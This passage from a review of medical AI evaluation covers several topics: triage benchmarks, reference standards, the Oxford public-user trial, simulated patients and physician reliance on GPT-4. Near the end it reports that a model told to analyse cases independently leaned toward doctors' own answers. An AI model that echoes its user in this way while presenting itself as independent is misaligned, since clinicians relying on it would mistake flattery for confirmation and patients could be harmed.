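Now 1,000 members of the public use it, and 2% of them have an emergency. The chatbot sends 18 of those 20 people to hospital, and also 98 of the 980 who don't need to go. Only 18 of its 116 warnings are right, or about 16%. In general, if *p* is the share of users who have an emergency,

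share of warnings that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

| | Half have an emergency | 2% have an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Warnings that are right | 90% | 16% |
| Reassurances that are right | 90% | 99.8% |

The chatbot's overall accuracy is the same in both groups, so accuracy alone doesn't show the change. A chatbot that told everyone to stay at home would miss every emergency and still be 98% accurate among the public. Whether 18 correct warnings justify 98 needless trips depends on how much the 18 people gain from going and what the trips cost, which are questions for tiers 5 and 6.

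The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, but they often change with the cases tested. The heart scan's specificity changed when researchers studied less selected patients. Language models' scores also depend on the cases. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59.8% on HealthBench overall but 31.6% on HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations.

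A test set can also be harder than ordinary use. For HealthBench Professional, doctors wrote about a third of the conversations while deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. The best score in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, is 63.4% after adjusting for answer length. That score may well understate how well the model answers routine questions. To estimate accuracy in use, evaluators need to score each type of case separately and weight the scores by how often each type occurs among users.

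### The form of the answer

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health advised too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies, but they had set strict rules for its answers. It had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (emergency department now), use only the information in the message, ask no questions and state how confident it was. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much these rules affect the results.

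They began with 17 scenarios of their own, covering similar complaints, and gave them to five leading models. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time when they received patient-style messages under the exam-style rules, and 70.1% of the time when they received the same messages without the rules and could answer freely. The difference was extreme in one asthma case. Three of the models recommended emergency care in all 25 of their free-text answers, but when they had to answer with a letter, they chose the right one 4, 6 and 0 times out of 25. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats.

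An early version of the paper presented this as evidence that natural conversation improves the models' performance. But the comparison removed the answer rules and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) at the same time, and it used the researchers' own scenarios. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on the 60 cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released, using six models and no system prompt. They varied the wording of the cases and the form of the answers separately. A doctor checked that the rewritten cases kept the same facts and urgency.

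| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level of urgency | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the exam rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time the combination closest to ordinary use scored worst, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim that natural conversation helps. The form of the answer can still raise or lower the score. Scores in the overall column differ by only a few points, but the rate for emergencies triples between the first row and the last.

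The free-text answers show why. Two of the six LLMs being tested had to convert each answer into a letter, and every emergency they rated too low received a C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For a patient with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the models typically advised getting medical care the same day, checking glucose and ketones at once, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. No letter on the scale fits that advice. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice to seek emergency care depend on something the model did not yet know, and 37% included a question to the patient, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

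The original 51.6% failure rate therefore looks fragile. It comes from 64 answers to 16 variants of four cases, which covered only two diagnoses, and 28 of the 33 answers counted as failures concerned asthma. However, Fraile Navarro and colleagues have not shown that ChatGPT Health is safe, because they had no access to it and ran only one variant of each case. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in the advice. Neither 17% nor 50% is a reliable estimate of how often these models fail people with emergencies. Real users also write less complete messages than the rewritten cases, which lowers accuracy further.

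### Who decides what is right

Another problem with the asthma cases is that the "right" answer may be wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled them D, but the doctor who audited the replication did not think D was the only defensible answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. The doctor reviewed 15 contested answers in detail, and the doctor's own judgement of the right urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six. Warner and colleagues also noticed that some newer models could correct poor reference answers, and that a strict grader would take points away for those corrections.

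Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for a machine learning conference, that this problem affects medical AI in general. Evaluators score models against doctors' opinions, clinical guidelines and drug labels, when they could use the outcomes of patients who received a treatment. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 LLM evaluations that a recent review had classed as being about treatment. In 702 of them (89%), the reference standard was guidelines or human opinion.

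Kaul and Khurshid's analysis of HealthBench shows that the same level of agreement with doctors can be consistent with very different levels of accuracy. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4.1 agrees with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. Kaul and Khurshid looked at the 5,105 examples in which GPT-4.1 and two doctors had each judged whether a reply was free of factual errors. The two doctors disagreed in about a quarter of them, and all three gave the same verdict in 66.2%. If those shared verdicts are right, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66.2%, if it is wrong in all the remaining examples, to 100%, if it is right in all of them. The doctors would be about 88% accurate in the first case and 78.5% in the second. The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes, but the data aren't enough to determine where.

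Guidelines have a different weakness, since they describe standard care for standard patients. Kaul and Khurshid discuss the published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure. Diltiazem was making her feet swell, and the drug she took for the swelling was worsening her potassium deficiency. Her doctor replaced the diltiazem and reduced the other drug, and she improved. Given the same case, OpenEvidence recommended more of the drug for swelling and described its advice as guideline-directed. An evaluator who scored that advice against the guidelines could well have marked it correct. Kaul and Khurshid chose this one case to illustrate the problem, so it isn't evidence of how often guidelines mislead.

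One objection Kaul and Khurshid consider is that any medical AI must follow guidelines and clinical consensus before anyone will deploy it. They reply that the evidence behind current practice is often uncertain, and that AI should help to improve it. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but agreement with guidelines still seems a sensible minimum for a chatbot that advises the public, because users cannot check a departure from them.

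Another objection is that randomised trials are an imperfect reference standard. They can be too small, lose participants or exclude typical patients, and they show the average effect of a treatment, not its effect on one person. Kaul and Khurshid think that researchers can partly correct for these faults by accounting for a trial's design and using data on individual participants. They concede that most databases of patient records are not ready for large-scale AI training and that the shift could take years. They also address the worry that a focus on treatment would devalue work on diagnosis and note-taking, where medical AI has had its main successes. They answer that medicine's turn toward patients' outcomes in the 1990s did not end laboratory research.

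One proposal for evaluation is to have models predict the results of completed trials. These results would be a better reference standard for questions about treatment, but the evidence would still be tier 2. Whether gains in accuracy predict gains in health is the separate problem of surrogate endpoints.

### What good accuracy evidence requires

To produce good tier 2 evidence, evaluators should first state the intended use. The cases should resemble those users will bring, in roughly the same proportions, and should be new to the model, which is the advantage of MedHELM's private datasets. Evaluators should test the actual product, run each case several times, and report missed emergencies separately from false alarms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues add that they should vary the wording and answer format, report how often graders disagree, and analyse cases with test results separately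 from cases with symptoms alone. In their free-text experiment, the models were right in 84.7% of cases with test results and 72.6% of cases with symptoms alone, and someone at home usually has only symptoms to report. They also want evaluators to let the model ask questions and to give it scripted replies before scoring its advice.

If a system states how sure it is, evaluators should check whether it is well calibrated. For example, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right should be right. Kaul and Khurshid consider calibration more important than accuracy for anyone who bases decisions on a prediction. MedHELM does not yet measure calibration systematically.

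Few benchmarks meet all of these conditions, but they are still worth running. Bedi and colleagues put the cost of running a model through all 37 MedHELM benchmarks at between $805 and $1,850, including the LLM jury. A developer can afford that for every new version. Other teams can repeat the public part of the test, and running it puts no patient at risk. The results can also correct false impressions, as the *Nature Medicine* comparison did for products that doctors might have trusted because they were made for medicine. General rankings are no substitute for medical benchmarks, since Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked at the 86th percentile on general benchmarks but the 44th on MedHELM.

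Benchmarks are most useful for ruling systems out. Three small models that Bedi and colleagues tested scored between 1% and 9% on a benchmark of medical calculations, so no trial with patients is needed to decide against using them unaided for drug doses. High scores are less informative, especially on old tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA*, an entry in a database of benchmark results, marks MedQA as saturated, meaning the leading models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Harder tests can separate them again for a while. The models that Warner and colleagues tested averaged about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions.

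## From a correct answer to the user's understanding

A user can consult an accurate chatbot and still misunderstand what is wrong with them. To measure this loss, researchers have to test the same model on the same cases twice, once alone and once with people asking it for help. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this in a randomised trial with members of the British public, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The trial is probably the best evidence so far at tier 3, the user's judgement, because the researchers kept the conversations and could trace where correct answers were lost.

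### How the Oxford trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether and how to get medical care, for illnesses ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined those lists into the reference standard. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

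The researchers recruited 1,298 adults online between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chat window connected to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

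Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of the five options for care and named every medical condition they considered relevant. Most did this for two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. The conditions a participant named counted as a correct answer if at least one was on the doctors' list. Since nobody was ill, the choice of care here too measures participants' judgement rather than their actions.

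### Where the right condition went missing

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

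When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When participants described the same scenarios in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Participants then named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. About 26 percentage points therefore disappeared during the conversation, and more than 30 between the conversation and the answer. (The split is approximate, because a participant could also name a relevant condition that the model had never mentioned.)

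Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because naming more conditions gives more chances of a match. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that answers with a long list has an advantage over them.

The comparison with the control group is fairer because it compares people with people. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group was also better at naming the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The paper's abstract describes the LLM users as "no better than the control group", which understates this result. But the control group did not do well either. If LLM users were right less than 34.5% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.76 means the control group was right less than about 48% of the time.

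Bean and colleagues did not establish why the control group did better. One possible reason is that a chatbot responds mainly to what the user has typed, while an NHS page lists a condition's typical symptoms, including those the reader has not thought about, and the reader can check them against the scenario.

### The choice of where to seek care

Users of all three models chose the right care about as often as the control group did. Across the trial, participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a real difference of about five percentage points in either direction. Participants in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

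This result arguably matters more to patients than the one about conditions, because someone who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind can still get the right treatment there. The LLM users had a poorer idea of what might be wrong, but this did not lead them to choose worse care.

There was also less accuracy to lose, because the models alone chose the right care in only 56.3% of cases, and Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people using it. Other studies suggest a similarly small margin. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well people and software judge where to seek care. LLMs alone were right 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, and laypeople alone 47.3% to 62.4%. The ranges overlap, so even users who followed such a model perfectly might gain little.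 Newer models leave users more room to improve, since the six that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested chose the right urgency for around 80% of written cases.

### Incomplete messages and ignored suggestions

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out information that the model needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

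Leaving out one detail could reverse the advice. Two participants given the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that participant to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but the second participant had also left out a fact that one question would have supplied. A doctor would probably have asked whether the headache came on suddenly, and would have worried about the stiff neck in any case.

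The models caused some of the errors. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, the response focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a Google study of how chatbots can draw out context, cites research in which LLMs did much worse when they received information over several messages than when they had it all at the start. If so, mentioning a forgotten symptom later may not fully correct the model's answer, although one participant with the kidney stone scenario did correct Llama 3's initial misreading and reached the right answer.

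The other loss occurred after the model had made a useful suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list. Picking suggestions at random would have scored about 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

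This is not surprising, since someone who could reliably choose between gallstones and indigestion would have less need of a chatbot. When the researchers asked participants to explain their choices, two seemed to have judged the model as they would a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Some participants limited what the model could tell them by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice" from it. Doctors who use AI also have trouble deciding when to rely on it, but they can check its suggestions against their own training.

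### Testing benchmarks and simulated users as substitutes

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues also tested whether two cheaper methods would have given the same results. The first was MedQA, the benchmark of exam questions. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their ten scenarios and compared each model's score on a topic with how well people using that model had done on the matching scenario.

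The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark for human candidates. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the model's score was higher than its users' accuracy, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while its users' accuracy was below 20%. Users did not reliably do well on the topics where their model did well in the exam. The exam questions supply the relevant facts and offer a short list of answers, so they involve neither of the steps at which participants missed the right condition.

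That lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap itself. Tinnitus had only six questions and subarachnoid haemorrhage only ten. With six questions, one lucky guess raises the score by 17 percentage points, and noise of that size can hide a real correlation. The comparison is also between topics for a given model. The trial had only three models, too few to show whether people do better with a model that has a higher overall score.

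The other method replaced the participants with an LLM. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult one of the three models before answering the same two questions. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for 300 conversations in total.

| | Models alone | Simulated users | Human users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | below 34.5% |
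| Chooses the right care | 56.3% | 57.3% | below 44.2% |

The simulated users lost some accuracy in naming conditions but none in choosing care. Their results also failed to show which scenarios would cause trouble for human users. With GPT-4o, if simulated users chose the right care 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, human users did so only about 3 points more often. For naming conditions, simulated users' accuracy on a scenario was unrelated to human users' accuracy with any of the models.

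The simulated users were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations, all ten runs chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care, whereas human participants given the same scenario disagreed. Running the same simulated patient ten times is closer to asking one person ten times than to asking ten people. Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove what it has learned about which symptoms matter, so it may well choose better details to report than a layperson.

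A better simulator might not have these faults, but a more capable model is not necessarily a better simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people, and simulated users gave more positive feedback than people did. The tasks were not medical, but this bias would be a serious problem in a study of whether users understand health advice.

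### Whether newer models ask for what they need

The three models in the Oxford trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could have added only about five percentage points. The most obvious objection to the trial is that these models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones will do better on medical benchmarks. But to improve users' results much, a newer model would have to get more information from the user, or present its suggestions in a way that makes the right one easier to pick.

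Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested whether models from mid-2026 get that information. They use "preformulation gap" to mean the distance between a patient's vague or misleading complaint and a problem that a clinician could work with. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and history alone agreed with the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 outpatients. A written test case usually starts after this work is done. Fraile Navarro and colleagues make the same point about triage cases, whose writers have already done much of the thinking.

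The researchers wrote four cases that open with a short, harmless-sounding or incomplete message and reveal danger signs later. In one, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The next three messages add that the patient is thirsty, has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis. The researchers sent these messages to one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, first without special instructions and then with an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

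| | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gives self-care advice before the patient has answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asks at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| First reply to the vomiting patient asks about long-term illness or medication | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Model corrects a dangerous plan once the patient mentions it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

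Without the instruction, the models often gave advice and asked questions in the same reply. A patient who feels ill may stop reading after the paragraph about bland food and miss the question about other conditions. But when the opening message sounded alarming, as with "chest hurt", all three models responded with emergency warning signs and questions. They also recognised the danger in the other cases once the patient gave the decisive facts.

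In those runs, the patient's messages followed a script, so the facts came out whether or not the model asked. Hua and colleagues therefore repeated two of the cases with a simulated patient who answered only what the model asked. In one case, the patient had skipped insulin. Diabetes came up before the point where the script had revealed this in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The instruction made the models ask questions first, but not necessarily the right ones. In the other case, a possible blood clot, the long car journey that had raised the patient's risk came up in all six conversations.

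The study was very small, with four cases, one run per model and condition, and no human users, and the researchers present it as a demonstration. It shows that models two years newer than those in the Oxford trial can still start giving advice before they have the facts, but not how often this happens or how often users leave before the facts come out.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested three models from a still newer family: GPT-6 Sol, Luna and Astra. Its health section pairs simulated patients who differ in how much information they volunteer, and all three models scored 9 to 12 points higher with the more forthcoming patient. In one pair, GPT-6 Sol met the patient's request for a focused answer both times, but it ended one conversation with much less information than the other. Following the user's wishes about style can therefore leave the model with a less complete history.

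### A larger benchmark with simulated patients

Amazon's health AI group has built a much larger test of this kind, *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). The group ran ten models on 1,200 scenarios in which a simulated patient talks to an agent that can book appointments, request prescriptions and arrange video calls. The agent sees the patient's medical record but not the reason for the visit, so it has to ask. To vary the patients, the researchers gave each one a personality. About half are cooperative, and the rest are anxious, terse, stoic, sceptical or confused. A stoic patient plays down symptoms, and a confused one is vague and forgets details.

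A panel of LLMs scored each conversation against 102 criteria reviewed by clinicians. The models differed most on triage, which means judging how urgently someone needs care. The weakest passed on triage in 32% of scenarios and the strongest in 88%. A typical failure was to carry out an administrative request, such as booking an appointment, without asking how serious the symptoms were. The strongest model scored 4.25 out of 5 overall.

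That large spread suggests that better models do handle the conversation better, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of the Oxford trial. But the evidence that the simulated patients were realistic is limited. When licensed clinicians rated the conversations for realism, 89% of their ratings were the top grade, though they noticed some patients using phrases such as "crisis level symptoms". A conversation can look natural to a clinician even if real patients would have left out more, misunderstood more or given up sooner. Bean and colleagues used a different test, comparing simulated users with people on the same cases, and the results did not match.

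*PatientAgentBench* also measures what the agent asks, advises and does, but not what a patient would conclude from it. It can therefore detect information lost from patient to model, but not from model to patient, where the loss in the Oxford trial was at least as large.

### People with symptoms of their own

Another objection is that the Oxford participants were acting. They earned £2.25 each, and nothing happened to them if they chose badly. A person in real pain has a stronger reason to read carefully, and can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover. But doctors had written out the participants' symptoms, while a real patient has to notice and describe them unaided. Acting could therefore have made the task harder or easier. It doesn't readily explain why LLM users did worse than the control group, who were acting too.

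In SymptomAI, the largest study of people with real symptoms, Breda and colleagues found that a chatbot was more accurate when it interviewed users than when it let them lead the conversation. All five versions of the chatbot used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not especially new, so the gain came from how the chatbot ran the conversation. This supports Bean and colleagues' view that missing information was part of the problem, and suggests that developers can reduce that problem without waiting for a better model.

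The researchers also gave 517 of the conversations to clinicians, who wrote their own lists of likely diagnoses. The chatbot's lists were more accurate, with an odds ratio of 2.56. This comparison shows how well the chatbot used the information, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot would have taken a better history than a doctor, because the clinicians could only read the conversations and couldn't ask questions.

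SymptomAI's accuracy figures are based on only 1,228 of the 13,917 people who completed a conversation. These people reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, which some may have misremembered. In a separate panel of 1,509 Americans recruited outside the Fitbit app, the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the right one 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the app's users, so the results do not seem specific to people who own fitness trackers. Participants saw a list of possible causes, but nobody measured which ones they then believed. Users in the Oxford trial had also seen correct suggestions in about two-thirds of conversations.

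In a smaller Google study, a chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients of one clinic while physicians watched every conversation. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a conversation for any of the safety reasons set in advance, but in up to six cases they corrected or added something. Google did not compare the chatbot with anything else. The result is encouraging evidence that supervised interviews are safe, but it provides little evidence about what patients understand when they use a chatbot alone.

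### A chatbot that prepares patients for an appointment

Google also tested an interviewing chatbot on a task where the main outcome is the user's state of mind. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, used the Google Health app to recruit American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some got an ordinary chatbot with minimal instructions, and others got one that asked about their situation, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

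| | Structured chatbot | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users who felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Users who felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Completed sessions that clinicians rated comprehensive throughout | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Completed sessions that clinicians rated safe throughout | 93.7% | 96.4% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for safety. As in SymptomAI, how the chatbot ran the conversation affected the results even when the model stayed the same.

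The trial is weaker than its size suggests. The researchers randomised 5,960 people but analysed conversations from only 802. They excluded 63% of the conversations with the ordinary chatbot and 54% of those with the structured one, mostly because the conversations were empty or unrelated to health. The remaining groups differed somewhat. For example, 35% of conversations with the structured chatbot were about seeing a specialist, compared with 23% of those with the ordinary one. Most of the benefit, including the gain in feeling prepared, remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of visit and other characteristics. Participants returned surveys for 460 of the 866 conversations.

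A bigger problem is that users can feel prepared without understanding. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between users' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, though they had been worse at naming the condition. Users' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence at tier 3 unless researchers also check what users believe afterwards against a reference standard.

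Tan and colleagues followed up with users after 14 days, but only 59 respondents had seen a clinician by then. About 70% in each group said they had raised the topics they had prepared. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that one chatbot is better than another but doesn't show whether either is better than a web search or a list of questions on paper.

### An unpublished trial with 6,360 people

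A trial in China comes closer to repeating the Oxford comparison with a newer model. Its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists an enrolment of 6,360, almost five times that of the Oxford trial. Participants read one of 48 short cases, guessed up to three possible causes and chose how soon the patient needed care. They then used either DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, or a search engine, and answered again. The copy of the registration published by Syfrah (2025) lists the main outcomes as whether the right diagnosis is among the guesses and whether the level of care is right.

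Participants answer before and after using the tool, so the researchers can see whether it changed a right answer to a wrong one, which the Oxford researchers could not. The study also uses 48 cases instead of Oxford's ten, so the result depends less on a few unusual illnesses. The researchers tested four models alone and 33 doctors on the same cases, so they can measure how much accuracy is lost when users answer with a model's help instead of the model answering alone.

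One exclusion rule could favour the LLM group. The researchers excluded search engine users who finished in under three minutes and DeepSeek users who finished in under six. If people who rush also answer badly, the stricter limit removes more of them from the LLM group.

The trial ended in July 2025, but its investigators do not appear to have published any results. No published trial seems to compare what members of the public conclude after using one of the late-2026 models with what they conclude without a chatbot. In such a trial, a control group that uses web search may now read an LLM's answer at the top of the page. Bean and colleagues largely avoided this problem because few searches returned an AI-written summary when they collected their data.

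## From advice to the user's decision

People can understand a chatbot's advice and still not follow it. At tier 4, the user's action, an evaluation has to show whether the advice changes what users do, and whether it does so in the right cases. Most experiments with professionals use written cases, so they record only what a doctor would decide.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can follow it or not.

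| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Good decision | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Error avoided |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that users follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. As with sensitivity and specificity, the two rates have different denominators, so researchers can't calculate either one from the overall share of advice that users follow.

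Suppose three doctors each get yes-or-no advice about the same 100 patients. The advice is right for 80 patients and wrong for 20, and each doctor follows it 80 times.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (out of 80) | 80 | 70 | 64 |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Overall adoption | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 12.5% | 20% |
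| Over-reliance | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 100 | 80 | 68 |

Doctor A follows the advice exactly when it is right. Doctor C is as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice, and would do better by always following it, which would give 80 correct decisions. If *a* is the share of advice that is right, *u* the under-reliance rate and *o* the over-reliance rate, then for yes-or-no decisions

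share of correct decisions = *a* × (1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*).

A doctor and an AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only if the doctor catches more errors than they introduce by rejecting right advice. This gets harder as the AI improves. A doctor who catches half of the AI's errors must reject fewer than 12.5% of its right answers if the AI is 80% accurate, but fewer than about 2.6% if it is 95% accurate.

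Both rates also count some agreement that the advice didn't cause, because a user may have reached the same answer alone. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers can record each user's answer before and after the advice, or compare users with a group that got none.

### Physicians with GPT-4

The best-known trials with doctors used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or their usual resources alone. The doctors had an hour for up to six cases, which were based on real patients and had never been published. For each case they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Other physicians graded the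 answers without knowing which group each came from.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92%.

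The gap between 76% and 92% may reflect weaker prompts as well as under-reliance. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while the doctors wrote their own, and more than half of the doctors used LLMs less than once a month, if at all. GPT-4 may therefore have given the doctors worse answers than it gave the researchers. The trial did not measure how much of the gap came from weaker prompts and how much from doctors dismissing good suggestions.

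The same group got a different result for treatment and other management decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 physicians five cases with no single right answer, such as a lung nodule found by accident in a patient who may not come back for follow-up. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and doctors without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). Those with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

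The scoring makes this result hard to interpret. Graders gave points for every reasonable answer and took none away for wrong ones, so a doctor who copied a long list from GPT-4 could gain points for the good items without losing any for the bad ones. This scoring can show under-reliance but can barely detect over-reliance. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that compares the two trials, lists scoring among the possible reasons for their different results, along with the type of task, the information available and the way doctors interacted with the model.

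### A more structured way of working

Goh and colleagues had suggested that training in prompting, or prompts built into the software, might help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a version of this with 70 physicians, using the same six cases and scoring method as the diagnosis trial. They built a custom version of GPT-4 and showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case, so the results didn't depend on how well the doctors described it. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other group answered alone, then pasted in their answers and received a synthesis of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

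| | Diagnosis trial (median) | Management trial (mean) | Structured workflow (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 | 92 | 70 |
| Without the LLM | 74% | 35.7% | 75% |
| With the LLM | 76% | 43.0% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| LLM alone | 92% | 43.7% | 87% |

This time the doctors scored clearly higher with the AI than without it, and the remaining gap between them and the AI alone was not statistically significant. The model was still from the GPT-4 family, so how the doctors worked with it probably explains more of the improvement than the model does. However, the 75% is the average of the first answers from doctors who later saw the AI's opinion, not the score of a randomised control group, and some of them might have improved simply by looking at the case again. It is close to the 74% that unaided doctors scored in the earlier trial.

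The researchers had doctors' answers from before and after the advice, so they could see who changed their answers. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but in the transcripts its analysis seemed to lean towards what the doctor had written. A doctor might take the model's agreement as independent confirmation when it partly reflects the doctor's own answers.

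### Radiologists and a chest X-ray model

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that doctors can make a similar mistake even when the software does not contribute to it. Their experiment with 227 professional radiologists used CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that gives the probability of various conditions on a chest X-ray. The radiologists saw past patients' X-rays either alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each medical condition, they estimated its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

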